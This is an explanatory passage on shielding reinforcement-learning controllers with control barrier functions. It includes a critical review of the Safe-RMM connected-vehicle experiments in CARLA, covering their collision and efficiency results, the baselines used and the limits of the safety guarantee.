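ISAACS and gameplay filters also train an adversary on the safety margin. At run time, before the robot carries out an action, a gameplay filter simulates that action followed by the safety policy, while the trained adversary tries to cause a failure. If the adversary succeeds, the robot follows the safety policy instead. The filter can miss failures if the simulator is inaccurate or the adversary is weak.

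### Correcting actions with a control barrier function

A shield checks or changes a policy's actions at run time, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the policy has learned. One way to build a shield is with a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is non-negative when the state $x$ is safe. The shield allows a control input $u$ only if

$$\dot b(x,u)+\alpha\big(b(x)\big)\ge0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. At the boundary itself, $b$ may not decrease at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

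Suppose a car must stay at least five metres from a parked truck and can set its speed $v$ directly. Let $b$ be the gap minus five metres and let $\alpha(b)=0.5\,b$. The condition becomes $v\le0.5\times(\text{gap}-5)$. The car may drive at up to 5 m/s when the gap is 15 metres, but only up to 1 m/s when it is 7 metres.

If the observed state $\hat x$ may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, a robust control barrier function requires the condition to hold for every state that could be the true one:

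$$\min_{\|w\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[\dot b(\hat x-w,u)+\alpha\big(b(\hat x-w)\big)\Big]\ge0.$$

With an error of up to 3 metres, an observed gap of 15 metres could really be 12, so the speed limit falls to 3.5 m/s.

The example assumes that the car can change speed instantly. A real car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres cannot slow to 5 m/s at once, so the shield may have no acceptable action left. To avoid this, the designer has to choose a barrier function that accounts for the brakes' limits. A robust invariant set accounts for them by definition, but finding one is difficult, and DRAC tries to do it by learning.

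### Safe-RMM: a robust policy with a shield

Zhang and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) combine a shield with robust training in Safe-RMM, a two-level system for connected and automated vehicles that share the road with human drivers.

At the upper level, each vehicle has a policy that chooses whether to change lanes and how much throttle to use. Training uses MAPPO and the worst-attack critic from WocaR-RL, without false observations. The reward favours speed and progress, and penalises collisions and cases where the lower-level controller cannot find an acceptable action.

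The lower level uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands. The controller follows the policy's choice as closely as the barrier condition allows. The barrier is an ellipse around the vehicle that grows in proportion to its speed. The barrier applies to a vehicle directly ahead, vehicles in a lane the car is entering, and vehicles merging into its lane.

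#### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. At an intersection, three automated vehicles crossed while two human-driven ones ran a red light at about 10 m/s. On a highway, three automated vehicles began behind three human-driven ones, one of which stopped and started again.

The automated vehicles knew their own state exactly but could misjudge the positions and speeds of others. Random errors ranged from −3 to 3. Two other conditions used persistent errors of 3.5 to 5.5 in either direction. One applied them to all vehicles during part of an episode, and the other applied them to some vehicles throughout it.

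The tests compared five systems:

- **Safe-RMM** has the robust critic and the MPC shield.
- **Safe-MM** is the same system without the robust critic.
- **MCP** uses a simpler type of controller, known as PID, with a barrier-function shield.
- **MP** uses a PID controller with no shield.
- **RULE** replaces the learned policy with fixed rules and uses a robust MPC controller.

Each cell in the table gives the number of collisions in 50 episodes, followed by the average efficiency return, which counts only speed and progress.

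| Scenario and system | No error | Random error | Persistent error, some vehicles | Persistent error, part of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: Safe-RMM | 0 / 162.9 | 0 / 161.4 | 0 / 162.2 | 0 / 161.8 |
| Intersection: Safe-MM | 0 / 157.9 | 0 / 155.7 | 0 / 155.9 | 0 / 155.7 |
| Intersection: MCP | 3 / 65.7 | 2 / 60.6 | 0 / 66.2 | 2 / 67.7 |
| Intersection: MP | 33 / 148.4 | 41 / 149.1 | 36 / 145.9 | 30 / 139.0 |
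| Intersection: RULE | 2 / 120.9 | 1 / 113.9 | 3 / 105.5 | 2 / 112.3 |
| Highway: Safe-RMM | 0 / 162.0 | 0 / 169.4 | 0 / 166.4 | 0 / 161.8 |
| Highway: Safe-MM | 0 / 161.3 | 0 / 168.7 | 0 / 168.7 | 0 / 163.0 |
| Highway: MCP | 0 / 56.8 | 2 / 55.8 | 1 / 60.7 | 2 / 58.4 |
| Highway: MP | 35 / 74.1 | 34 / 74.5 | 38 / 73.8 | 38 / 74.5 |

The unshielded system, MP, crashed in 30 to 41 of the 50 episodes at the intersection and in 34 to 38 on the highway. Yet its efficiency return at the intersection was about 90% of Safe-RMM's and higher than RULE's in every condition. Comparing only efficiency would therefore have ranked MP above RULE, which crashed in at most three episodes.

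#### What the robust critic added

Neither Safe-RMM nor Safe-MM had any collisions, so the experiment gives no evidence that the robust critic prevented crashes once the shield was in place.

The critic may have improved efficiency at the intersection, where Safe-RMM earned 3% to 4% more reward than Safe-MM. On the highway, it earned no more on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small differences in the other vehicles' positions matter more at the intersection, where a car has to decide whether to pass first or yield. On the highway, planning for the worst case may make a car give up progress for little benefit.

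Most of the gain at the intersection does not seem to come from coping with false observations. Safe-RMM was already 5.0 points ahead without errors, and its lead grew only to between 5.7 and 6.3 points with them. The table also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so part of this small increase could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a policy with the robust critic but no shield, so the experiment cannot show how many of MP's crashes robust training alone would have prevented.

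#### What the shield added

Safe-MM differs from MP in both its shield and its better controller. MCP and MP both use a PID controller, so comparing them better isolates the shield's effect. Across the four conditions at the intersection, MP had 140 collisions in 200 episodes and MCP had 7. With the shield, efficiency return also fell by more than half, a loss Safe-MM avoided with its MPC controller.

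It is unclear whether MP is a fair baseline. The paper lists Safe-RMM, Safe-MM and MCP as the three trained models and does not describe separate training for MP. If MP uses a policy trained with a shield, that policy may never have learned to avoid dangerous actions because the shield corrected them. Removing the shield would then produce more crashes than training without one from the start.

RULE has a robust MPC controller and a planner based on a method with a safety guarantee, but it still crashed in 8 of 200 episodes, including 2 of the 50 without observation errors. A robust controller alone therefore doesn't explain why Safe-RMM had no crashes.

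#### Whether the guarantee covers the tests

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for the proof that the robust barrier condition keeps vehicles in the safe set. The proof applies only if the observation errors stay within the bound $\epsilon$, but the paper does not give a value for $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ was 3, the random errors were within the bound and all the persistent errors were outside it. The tests may therefore have gone beyond what the guarantee covers, in which case the lack of collisions is encouraging but does not test the guarantee.

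The paper also describes the controller inconsistently. According to the text, the controller uses the robust barrier condition, but the optimisation problem lists the ordinary one, which assumes that the observed state is correct. If the controller used the ordinary condition, the robust guarantee would not apply to it.

The guarantee also depends on a correct model of the vehicle's motion. The controller's model includes position, heading and speed, but not tyre grip, so a skidding car would not move as predicted. The controller also has to anticipate other vehicles, and a human driver can hit a car that cannot escape.

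Finally, the controller must always have an acceptable action. The training reward penalises situations in which it has none, which discourages them but does not rule them out. The paper does not report how often these situations occurred or what the vehicle did in them.

The barrier may be too weak at low speeds. The ellipse shrinks in proportion to the car's speed, so at low enough speeds it is smaller than the car. Two slow vehicles could then touch without violating the condition, unless the controller has a rule that the formula leaves out.

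Even without these concerns, 50 episodes without a collision are compatible with a crash rate of up to almost 6% in each condition. Pooling all 400 of Safe-RMM's episodes lowers this limit to about 0.75%, but only for the average crash rate across the eight conditions.

#### How the results compare with other experiments

MP was highly efficient at the intersection but crashed often. This resembles the result for domain randomisation in the 2026 RobustRLlib drawer test, which also reported performance and violations separately.

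Adding an explicit requirement does not always eliminate violations. SPiDR still broke the strain limit in some drawer episodes, and EpiRC-PGS failed to meet the limit in the 2025 river experiment by Ganguly and colleagues. Safe-RMM has a better record, but its tests count only collisions, so a vehicle that repeatedly passed within centimetres of another would have had a perfect score. The other two experiments measure a cost that can build up gradually.

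The effect on reward also varied. SPiDR lost no performance compared with domain randomisation, whereas MCP was less than half as efficient as MP at the intersection. The loss therefore depends on both the requirement and how a system enforces it.
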